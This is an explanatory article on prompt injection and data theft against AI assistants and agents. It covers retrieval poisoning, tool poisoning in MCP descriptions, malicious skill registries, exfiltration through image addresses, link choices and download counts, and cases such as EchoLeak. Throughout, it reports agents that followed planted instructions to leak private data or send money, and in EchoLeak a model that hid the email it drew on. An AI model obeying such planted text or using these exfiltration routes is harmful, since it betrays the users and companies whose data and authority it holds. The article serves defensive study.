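Attackers may not have needed an account for long. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI had begun to include uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought an instruction hidden in a PDF would very likely work if an employee uploaded the file.

The system needed to consider who could write to each source, as well as who could read it, before putting that source in the same context as a secret. Checking read permissions alone would not have prevented the theft, because every check would have passed.

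### Defences and what they cost

A collection can record who wrote each passage and how it got there. The software can then exclude some sources, rank others higher or tell the user where a claim comes from. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. In the Latvian study, assistants rarely identified state-affiliated sources as such. Most of those sources operate openly, so even a simple list of owners would have covered most of the citations. But Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalize small firms that are only describing their own products.

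Separate indexes are a stricter way to apply provenance. A company could keep one index for confidential material and another for text that outsiders or any colleague can write, and never let a single answer draw on both. This would have prevented an assistant from combining the attacker's Slack message with the key. It would also prevent the assistant from comparing the caterer's email with a confidential budget, which is the kind of task people buy an assistant to do.

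Another approach is to require that an answer stay the same if any one passage is removed. For example, the model can answer the question from each passage separately, and the software can count the answers as votes. If the leading answer is at least two votes ahead, removing one passage can't change the winner. RobustRAG similarly has the model read passages in isolation and then combines the results.

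Zhang and colleagues tested it and several other defences on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows accuracy when the search never returned the planted text, so any drop in that column comes from the defence.

| Defence | Success of PoisonedRAG | Success of CorruptRAG | Accuracy when no planted text arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Filter for unusual text | 60% | 89% | 96% |
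| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 82% |

The filter for unusual text failed because planted passages can read like ordinary prose. AstuteRAG compares the passages with what the model learned in training. That may help with trivia, but no model has learned this caterer's cancellation terms. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, did best by a wide margin. However, TrustRAG and RobustRAG also lost the most accuracy without an attack, at 17 and 15 percentage points respectively. RobustRAG's loss came mostly from refusals to answer. Korn's debating system, which also starts from one passage at a time, similarly gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions without an attack, although Korn's version departed from the original design.

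Some filters may need less computation. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* presents RAGDefender, which removes suspicious passages after the search, and reports an attack success rate of 4% in its best case. But the attackers in all these tests used existing methods without adapting them to the defence, so the success rates probably understate how often an attacker who knows the defence would succeed.

Voting has a further weakness on the web, because votes are counted by passage and one author can write many passages. An answer that would stay the same if any one page were removed may still depend entirely on a network of 150 sites that republish the same articles. The software would have to count independent publishers, which is difficult when a network hides its ownership.

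Inside the company, by contrast, only the contract gives the real cancellation terms, so the contract and the planted note get one vote each. Adding more correct sources, which worked well in Zhang and colleagues' test, isn't possible when only one exists. The software could break the tie by giving a signed contract more weight than an unsigned note, provided that someone has recorded which documents are signed and that the contract ranks high enough to be read.

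## Tools as routes from text to action

A false answer about the caterer's cancellation terms does the company no harm until somebody acts on it. An assistant with a mail tool can act on it within seconds by emailing the caterer to cancel the lunch.

### One tool call, step by step

The model starts with the tool descriptions already in its context window. The part of a description that lists the tool's inputs is called a schema. (If an outside firm wrote the description, that text can mislead the model too.) To send the headcount, the model writes a call that fits the schema:

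```
{ "name": "send_mail",
  "input": { "to": "orders@caterer.example",
             "subject": "Thursday's lunch",
             "body": "There will be 42 of us." } }
```

The model writes a tool call as text, and the surrounding software reads it, checks its form and runs it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a tool call syntactically valid if it fits the schema, but semantically authorized only if the rules allow that operation with that information, for that purpose and recipient. Ordinary tool permissions determine whether an assistant may send email, but not whether it may include a confidential budget in a message to a caterer.

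A tool call also runs with somebody's permissions. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, uses the permissions of the employee who runs it. Meta's support assistant used the service's own permissions, so it could change accounts that the person typing had no right to change.

Finally, the software adds the tool's result to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, write one turn of this loop as follows:

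a = T_LLM(c)

(c, o) → ( T_int(a, c), T_ext(a, o) )

Here c is the context, a is the action the model proposes, and o is the state of the world outside the context, such as the inbox and the calendar. T_int adds the tool results to the context, and T_ext applies the action's effects to the outside world.

The loop gives an attacker two openings. T_int brings in text that outsiders wrote, as when a mail search returns the caterer's email. T_ext turns the model's mistakes into actions, because the software runs a bad call just as it would a good one. Alpay and Alpay point out that tool results can be closer to instructions than retrieved passages, since they may describe what the agent should do next. An ordinary example is an error message with an instruction to log in again.

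Once the caterer's email is in the context, the software can't easily determine why the model proposed a tool call. The model might send an email with the event plan attached to fulfill the employee's request or to follow a planted instruction, and the call could be identical in both cases.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a version of this problem that predates language models, in a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use, and the billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging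 notes. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler can't reject every file in another directory, because customers have good reasons to put their notes elsewhere. Checking for the name of the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. At one point the rules for opening a file needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

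He traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the debugging notes. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

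The office assistant can become a confused deputy too. Suppose the caterer's email tells the assistant to forward the event plan to an outside address. The caterer can't open the company's documents, but the assistant can, and it can also send mail in the employee's name. If it obeys, it uses her authority on the caterer's behalf. The software would check whether she may open the plan and send mail, and both checks would pass. Hardy's remark about when the code became wrong also applies, because adding a sending tool makes an old weakness more dangerous without any change to the model.

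Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents, but Hardy's story is an imperfect analogy for them. In the story, the attacker ran the compiler, and the company had given it the dangerous permissions. If the compiler had opened the debugging file with only the customer's permissions, the attack would have failed. Meta's support assistant fits that pattern well. The office assistant doesn't, because it already runs with only the employee's permissions, and those are the ones the caterer wants to use.

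The compiler also did only the job its programmers gave it. A customer could choose where it wrote its output, whereas planted text can influence which tools a model calls, with what inputs and in what order. The compiler was also predictable, while a model may ignore the line in the caterer's email on one run and follow it on the next.

Capabilities work best when the program reliably uses each one for its intended purpose. A programmer can ensure that debugging notes always go to the customer's file, but a model chooses among its tools after reading everything in the window, including the caterer's email. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, relate protection against such attacks to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted operations. The office assistant can't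 fully meet that requirement, because the caterer's email has to influence the reply. A capability to write only to the caterer would still stop the assistant from sending the event plan to a stranger, though not from telling the caterer too much.

### How tools that only read can leak data

A tool that fetches web pages can leak data even though it changes nothing. In the CoSnitch attack, Copilot leaked mailbox data by opening a web address that contained it. To open an address, the software has to send it to the server, whose owner can read it in the request log even if the page doesn't exist.

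Displayed images can leak data in the same way. Many chat windows and mail programs automatically load an image from whatever address the text gives, so the request goes out as soon as the message appears. Unlike the disguised link in the Slack AI attack, the image doesn't require a click. Willison describes this technique as a common form of data theft from chatbots.

Anthropic anticipated the problem when it released a web-fetching tool for developers in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct addresses for the tool, which accepts only those that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's messages or in the results of earlier searches and fetches. Software enforces this rule, so planted text can't persuade the model to ignore it. Anthropic still warned of "residual risk" and advised developers worried about data theft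 to restrict the tool to known sites, limit the number of fetches or turn it off.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul exploited a gap in this rule in a test that got Claude to give away a user's personal details. Willison (2026) explains that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker's page could therefore offer a series of ready-made links, and Claude revealed the information through its choice of links, without having to construct an address. One choice among 26 links can convey a letter of the alphabet.

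Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages. This makes the tool somewhat less useful, since Claude can now open a linked page only if the user supplies its address or a search returns it.

Restricting an agent to reputable sites can fail for a similar reason, because an attacker may be able to use those sites to collect data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that involved Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The site counted each fetch of a file as a download, so planted text could make the agent fetch files in a pattern that encoded private data. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. In another case, from January 2026, a planted email got the mail program Superhuman to send the contents of dozens of sensitive emails to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images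 from Google's document site, and, as Willison notes, a form on that site can store data that arrives in an image request. Superhuman quickly fixed the problem.

### A message to the user herself

The Copilot Cowork attack, which Willison discussed on 26 May 2026, used a message sent to the user rather than directly to the attacker. Microsoft's documentation stated that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sent messages to its own user without asking, and that users had no setting to change this.

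The exception could let an attacker obtain the user's files, though it seems reasonable because she can already read everything in them. The messages could contain images from outside servers, and Cowork could obtain links that let anyone who had them download a file. In PromptArmor's test, planted text made Cowork put such links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When she opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server. Cowork's record of its actions did not show the message's content, even when the user clicked on the step.

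PromptArmor had planted the text in a skill, a file of instructions that a user adds to an agent. The text took up five of the file's 81 lines, and the attack worked in all five trials. With the more advanced Claude Opus 4.7 selected, Cowork leaked more files than on its automatic setting because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents. Five trials by a company that sells protection show that the attack was practical, but not how often other planted text would succeed.

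PromptArmor considers the leak a risk of the design, not a specific bug. Messages to oneself, images in messages and download links are useful, and none is dangerous on its own. Administrators can block file downloads, but then users can't open those files in Word or Excel.

Data can also leave through a tool designed to send it. Dong and colleagues gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to write a tool call for a product offer. A memo from an untrusted source claimed that the offer required these details. In 40 of the 90 sessions in which the stated policy restricted the use of these details, the model included at least one protected detail in the call.

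Stricter policy wording helped, but unevenly. Under the strictest of four policies, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed something in 8 of 18 sessions. The sample was small, and the researchers captured the calls without sending them anywhere. The calls matched their schemas, so checking their format would not have revealed a problem.

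### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data with planted text: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The office assistant has all three because it can read the employee's mailbox, receives email from strangers, and can send mail or request web addresses.

Willison lists 17 products and services affected by this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Such a fix protects the data but doesn't make the model better at ignoring planted instructions.

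He is more concerned about people who combine tools themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, makes this easy. A single connector can supply all three features. GitHub's, for example, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes.

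The trifecta nearly defines theft by planted text, which requires private data to steal, outsiders' text to carry the instruction, and a way to send the data to the attacker. The difficulty is knowing whether every way out is closed. Anthropic's rule about addresses, Superhuman's list of permitted sites and Microsoft's approval step each left one open.

The trifecta also doesn't determine how likely theft is. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three features. A year later, nobody managed it in the public challenge, although the assistant apparently had all three. One of its rules forbade sending data to outside addresses, which suggests that it could send data there.

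Many harms don't require all three features. For the office assistant, with a payment tool added, the requirements would be these.

| Harm | Outsiders' text | Private data | Way to send data out | Tool that changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives the event plan | Needed | Needed | Needed | |
| Planted text gets the calendar deleted | Needed | | | Needed |
| Planted text gets a false invoice paid | Needed | | | Needed |
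| The employee gets false cancellation terms | Needed | | | |
| The assistant deletes the wrong file by mistake | | | | Needed |

Only the theft of the event plan needs the full trifecta. Hardy's compiler leaked nothing either, and the damage was the loss of the billing records. In March 2026, Willison described a more recent example, a flaw in an agent from the data company Snowflake. Text planted at the bottom of a code project's introductory file made the agent download and run a malicious program. The attack needed an agent that read text from outsiders and had a tool that ran commands. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

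Willison does not present the trifecta as a complete list of dangers. He treats accidental damage, such as clearing a live database, as a separate problem from prompt injection, and worries more about prompt injection. OpenAI likewise warns that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers in Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests. Blocking the routes by which data can leave would keep the event plan inside the company, but it would not protect the calendar from deletion or stop a false payment.

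### InjecAgent

In 2024, two research groups built test sets covering both theft and direct harm. For *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) started from 330 existing tool definitions and found 17 tools that return text an outsider could alter, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. They used GPT-4 to write one user request for each tool, then corrected the requests by hand.

They also wrote 62 attacker goals, each with its own tool. Thirty were to cause direct harm, for example by transferring money or unlocking a front door, and 32 were to steal data and email it to the attacker. Combining each of the 17 requests with every goal gave 1,054 cases.

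These tests simulated the tools. The model received a prepared tool result, with the attacker's instruction in a field that an outsider could fill in freely, such as the text of a review. The researchers recorded what the model did next. If the model tried to retrieve private data, GPT-4 generated fake data so that the test could continue and show whether the model emailed it to the attacker.

GPT-4, with the tools explained in its prompt, carried out the attacker's instruction in 23.6% of usable outputs. When a stock demand for obedience preceded the instruction, the rate rose to 47.0%. For a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools, the rate was only 6.6% without the demand and 7.1% with it. Claude 2 was the only agent for which the demand lowered the rate, from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the demand may have helped the model detect the attack.

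The version of GPT-4 with tools explained in its prompt completed 31.9% of the thefts and 14.7% of the directly harmful actions, which shows that attacks without the full trifecta worked, though less often. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to actions such as transferring money being more obviously harmful. A request to look up someone's records can look like ordinary work. After retrieving the data, GPT-4 sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

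Across the agents, an attack's success depended more on the user's request than on the attacker's goal. The attacker's instructions worked better in fields that can hold almost any text, such as a social media post, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. Zhan and colleagues think this is because an instruction blends in better where people write freely.

InjecAgent simplifies the problem in several ways. The attacker's instruction filled the whole field, with no genuine review or note around it, and each attack took at most two steps. Every theft also ended with a message-sending tool, so the results don't cover leaks through web addresses or displayed images.

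### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides working simulations in which an agent has to choose its own tools and finish the user's task. Each simulation stores data such as an inbox, a bank account or a set of bookings, which the tools read and change. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same simulation.

| Simulation | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
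|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Some goals involve theft, such as emailing a security code to the attacker. Others cause direct harm, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible or booking the most expensive hotel in Paris.

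Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to determine whether an attack succeeded, by checking whether the money moved or the email was sent. They avoided using a language model as the judge because text that manipulated the agent might also manipulate the judge.

They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

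No agent in the original tests solved more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The strongest single attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives a rate below 25% for the best agents, which doesn't fit this result. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

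Success rates for attacks on GPT-4o varied widely around the average. Attacks in the Slack simulation succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. One travel attack never succeeded. It required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal information, and GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried having the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which cut attack success to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The employee's request to the office assistant has the same problem, because sending the headcount and forwarding the event plan to a stranger both require the mail tool.

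The models in these first tests are now several generations old, but researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a set that has grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

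## Plugins, connectors and skills written by third parties

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both assume that an attacker can write content that a tool returns, such as an email, but can't write the tool itself. Yet many assistants now use tools that their developers didn't write. If the caterer publishes a connector for checking orders, the office assistant's developer may be able to add it in minutes. The caterer then controls the tool description that the model reads and what the tool does when the model calls it.

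### From plugins to skill files

In March 2023, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside companies' plugins, such as ones that could search for flights or order groceries. Each company supplied a description of its plugin for the model to read, and OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them. OpenAI retired the system in 2024.

Anthropic introduced MCP late that year. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any assistant that supports the standard, and it can run on the user's machine or its author's. When an assistant connects, the server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the assistant's software puts them in the context window. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of servers appeared in less than a year.

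A skill, like the one in the Copilot Cowork attack, can be even simpler. It is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. Guo, Jia and colleagues explain in *MalSkillBench* (2026) that an agent reads each skill's short header when a session starts. If a request matches a header, the agent loads that skill's full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. One directory lists more than 1.6 million skills.

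### Influence before the tool runs

A malicious description has an advantage over a malicious email because models are supposed to take guidance from descriptions. Anthropic's software merges descriptions into the system prompt, so the caterer's description would appear beside the developer's instructions, without the low-ranking tag that marks a tool result.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) drew attention to this attack, calling it "tool poisoning". The company built a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor, a programming agent, followed them. The user had to approve the call, but the approval box didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the stolen login key.

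A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to software packages that turn malicious in an update.

The company also found that one tool's description can alter how the model uses another tool, an attack called "shadowing". When the adding tool's description contained a false rule about email, Cursor used a trusted mail tool to send every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The adding tool didn't have to run, and the changed recipient appeared only in the mail tool's inputs.

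SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration that combined the last two methods. After a server offering a random fact of the day changed its description, the agent sent the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the genuine WhatsApp tool. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, has demonstrated that these attacks can work, but not how often they do.

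### Tests on real servers

Wang and colleagues measured this with the real tool lists of 45 MCP servers, which had 353 tools. They used language models to write poisoned tools to go with them, then checked the results by hand. This gave 1,348 test cases, although the paper's counts by attack type add up to 1,497.

In each case, the model received a server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model used a real tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned tool's description.

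Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. The most effective attacks, with a 46.7% success rate, changed an input in a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. Wang and colleagues think these are harder for a model to detect because the call fits the request.

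Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. But InjecAgent's instructions succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against the same model when they were moved into tool descriptions. An instruction that works in a tool result can evidently fail in a tool description, which the model reads before it has a task, so tests of one don't predict results for the other.

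All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same cases on five newer models without extra protection. On average, the models resisted 62.1% of the attacks in MCPTox and 56.7% of those in a test of poisoned skill files. They resisted at least 92.8% of injections in web pages and other retrieved content.

The tests differ in more than where the text appears, so the gap may not be due only to the use of descriptions and skills. But it fits the idea that models have learned to resist certain kinds of text, such as instructions in a web page, where they are out of place. An injected instruction is less out of place in a skill file because the file consists of instructions.

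### A mail tool that copied every email

Koi, a security company, describes postmark-mcp, a package on the public JavaScript registry npm, as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package let assistants send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service, and its publisher had copied Postmark's own code and used the same name. Fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server, without needing to mislead a model.

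The assistant could call the right tool with the right recipient and still leak the email, because the tool itself copied it. Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package and that its services remained secure.

Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed from npm, which is consistent with 1,500 in one week but not with months of use. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package appeared on 15 September 2025 and turned malicious two days later. That makes Koi's description of the tool as part of developers' daily routine hard to believe. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept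 working.

Some packages use MCP only to lure people into installing them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes one from June 2026 with a name similar to that of an official database server. It sent out information about the computer as soon as someone installed it, before any model could use it.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, became very popular in early 2026, as did ClawHub, its public registry of skills. Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Of those, 335 used fake prerequisites to install a program that steals data from Macs.

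*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Publishing a skill required only the instruction file and an account more than a week old.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. The share is 12% in Koi's figures. Bitdefender estimated about 17% for the skills it analysed from the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Snyk, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in an audit of 3,984 skills, or about 2%, according to Guo and colleagues. The auditors looked at different samples and may have counted different things, so none of these rates describes the registry as a whole.

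### What is new about these attacks

Most of these attacks resemble ordinary attacks on the software supply chain, in which criminals publish a harmful package under a trusted name or slip harmful code into an update. Guo and colleagues examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of them. One skill, presented as a calculator, contained code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer and was almost identical to code in a malicious Python package.

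An attacker using a fake prerequisite once had to persuade a person to download and run something, but an agent may now download and run it on its own as a step towards finishing the user's task. A request for a password can look like account setup, and copying files can look like gathering background information.

Unit 42 emphasizes that a skill gains the agent's full authority, including its logged-in sessions. Ordinary packages are similar, since they usually run with the permissions of the person who installed them. The bigger difference is that a skill can use that authority through instructions alone, with no harmful code to find.

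Guo and colleagues thought only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) were different in kind. These targeted the agent's own goals and settings. One added a startup command that fetched the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Others rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that the agent would collect other agents' system prompts and spread the same purpose to them.

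### When the product is genuine

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted putting instructions for AI agents in its error messages. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer's agent had used the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when ordinary queries began to fail. Some replies contained requests for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

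The company called this a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent supplied anything. The company's explanation is incomplete, because the prompt later appeared again in response to a single request that carried the tool's identifying text. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

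Here the tool's legitimate supplier planted the text, and it had a motive that many companies share. The office assistant's developer would have had no reason to distrust the connection. The developer who reported the problem checked the server's certificate, which proves who runs a site, and found it valid.

Kiro, Amazon's AI programming environment, lets users add tools through "Powers", which bundle MCP connections with instructions on when to use them. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard found a way to leak data through this feature.

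The planted text was in a software project, not in a Power. If a user opened the project through a particular kind of file and sent the agent any message, the agent could read private data and write it into Kiro's configuration. Another part of Kiro then used that configuration to make a network request that sent the data out. Attackers could therefore use the Powers feature to steal data even if every Power came from an honest developer.

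Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* gives 11 December 2025 as the date the flaw was discovered and reported to Amazon. Amazon fixed it in January 2026, and the details came out in August. In June, Amazon had fixed a separate flaw that let hidden text on a web page make Kiro rewrite its own list of MCP servers. An attacker who can change that list may not need to persuade anyone to install a connector.

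In April 2026, the security company LayerX showed that another browser extension could send any prompt to Claude for Chrome, which lets Claude work in the user's browser. Anthropic's software checked that a message came from the claude.ai site, but not which script on that site had sent it. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

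Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks with a fake mouse click, according to The Hacker News (2026). Malwarebytes reports in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) that the fix changed what could be asked but "not who could ask". By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran at once if the user had turned on "Act without asking".

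Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and The Hacker News confirmed that it was still in version 1.0.80, released in July. No patch existed as of 14 July.

Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but Anthropic itself wrote the prompts. The flaw is more like CoSnitch, in which Copilot ran a prompt from a link as if the user had sent it. The result was the same whichever Claude model the user chose, because the software had already treated a script as the user before the model received anything.

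### What signatures and pinning can catch

A digital signature ties a package to its publisher. Anyone who required Postmark's signature would have rejected postmark-mcp, because Postmark had never published its server on npm. *SoK* (2026) notes that ClawHub started without signing, dependency checks or automated scanning. But a signature can't show that a package is harmless, just as Alibaba Cloud's valid certificate didn't make its error messages safe to obey.

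Version pinning makes software accept only the exact version a user approved, identified by a fingerprint computed from its contents. Invariant Labs recommends pinning tool descriptions, which would block changes made after approval. Pinning would also have protected people who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp, but not those who first installed version 1.0.16.

However, users who pin an old version also miss security fixes such as Amazon's. Pinning works poorly for a server that runs on its author's machines, because the user can pin the description but not the server's code or the text it returns. If the caterer's connector works this way, the caterer can change its behaviour without changing the description.

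### What review and scanning can catch

Reviewers have to keep up with the registry's growth. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Almost 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Reviewers could not narrow the work much by checking only skills that ask for powerful abilities, because 85% of the readable ones contained text suggesting such abilities, most often running commands or using the network.

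After the first attacks, OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus programs, but warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet". Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displays and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered.

To check the scanners' results, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills, drawn from 276 for which the researchers had exact files. They flagged skills that they thought a person should check, which didn't mean the skills were malicious. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, and the worst caught 22%. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. The small pool of skills doesn't represent the whole registry.

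Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those that worked when an agent ran them in isolation.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
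| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Sentry's scanner would produce mostly false alarms in a registry where few skills are malicious. If 2% of 10,000 skills were malicious, a rate close to Snyk's figure, the scanner would catch 197 of the 200 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. About 8% of its warnings would be correct, and somebody would have to check the rest.

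VirusTotal, by contrast, almost never raises a false alarm but misses most of the malicious skills in the full set. Its detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on the malicious skills found on ClawHub, because most of those delivered recognizable malware. A registry that tested its scanner only on past attacks would therefore overestimate its protection.

Instructions are harder to judge than code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with harmful code, 74.8% of those that relied on instructions, and only 35.8% of those written to slant an agent's answers. A skill that slants answers may contain no code and ask for no passwords. If a skill for choosing caterers always recommends the same one, it could be a paid advertisement or reflect its author's sincere preference.

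## How the routes combine in a single attack

A reviewer examining a skill on its own can't see which other tools an agent will use with it. Other parts of an application are also hard to judge in isolation. A search that returns a stranger's email does little harm unless the model acts on the email, and a browser that loads images automatically does little harm unless someone can get private data into an image's address. Two closed cases show how such weaknesses combine. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, while the attack on the coding tool Cline led to a real unauthorized release.

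### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft about a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that let a stranger steal this data by sending one email. Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

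*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the attack still required them to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

Microsoft relied on classifiers, programs trained to recognize prompt injections, to block injections before they reached the model. The researchers' email got past them because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient. Ordinary work email is full of instructions to people, so a classifier can't block every email that contains them. A classifier that caught this email would have stopped the attack, but perhaps only until the attacker reworded it.

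**Retrieval.** The researchers assumed that Copilot's search ranked passages by similarity, though they didn't know how it worked. They wrote one long email covering many workplace subjects, so that some part of it would match many different questions. Copilot retrieved it in their tests on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often. The attack would have stopped here if the search had left out mail from unknown senders whenever it drew on internal material. Employees would then have lost some useful answers, as they would with separate indexes.

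The email was now in the context window with private data, and the model followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive information into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files for it, which is close to Hardy's confused deputy. The model also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the user could not tell from the answer that the email was its source. The attack would have failed if the model had treated the email only as data.

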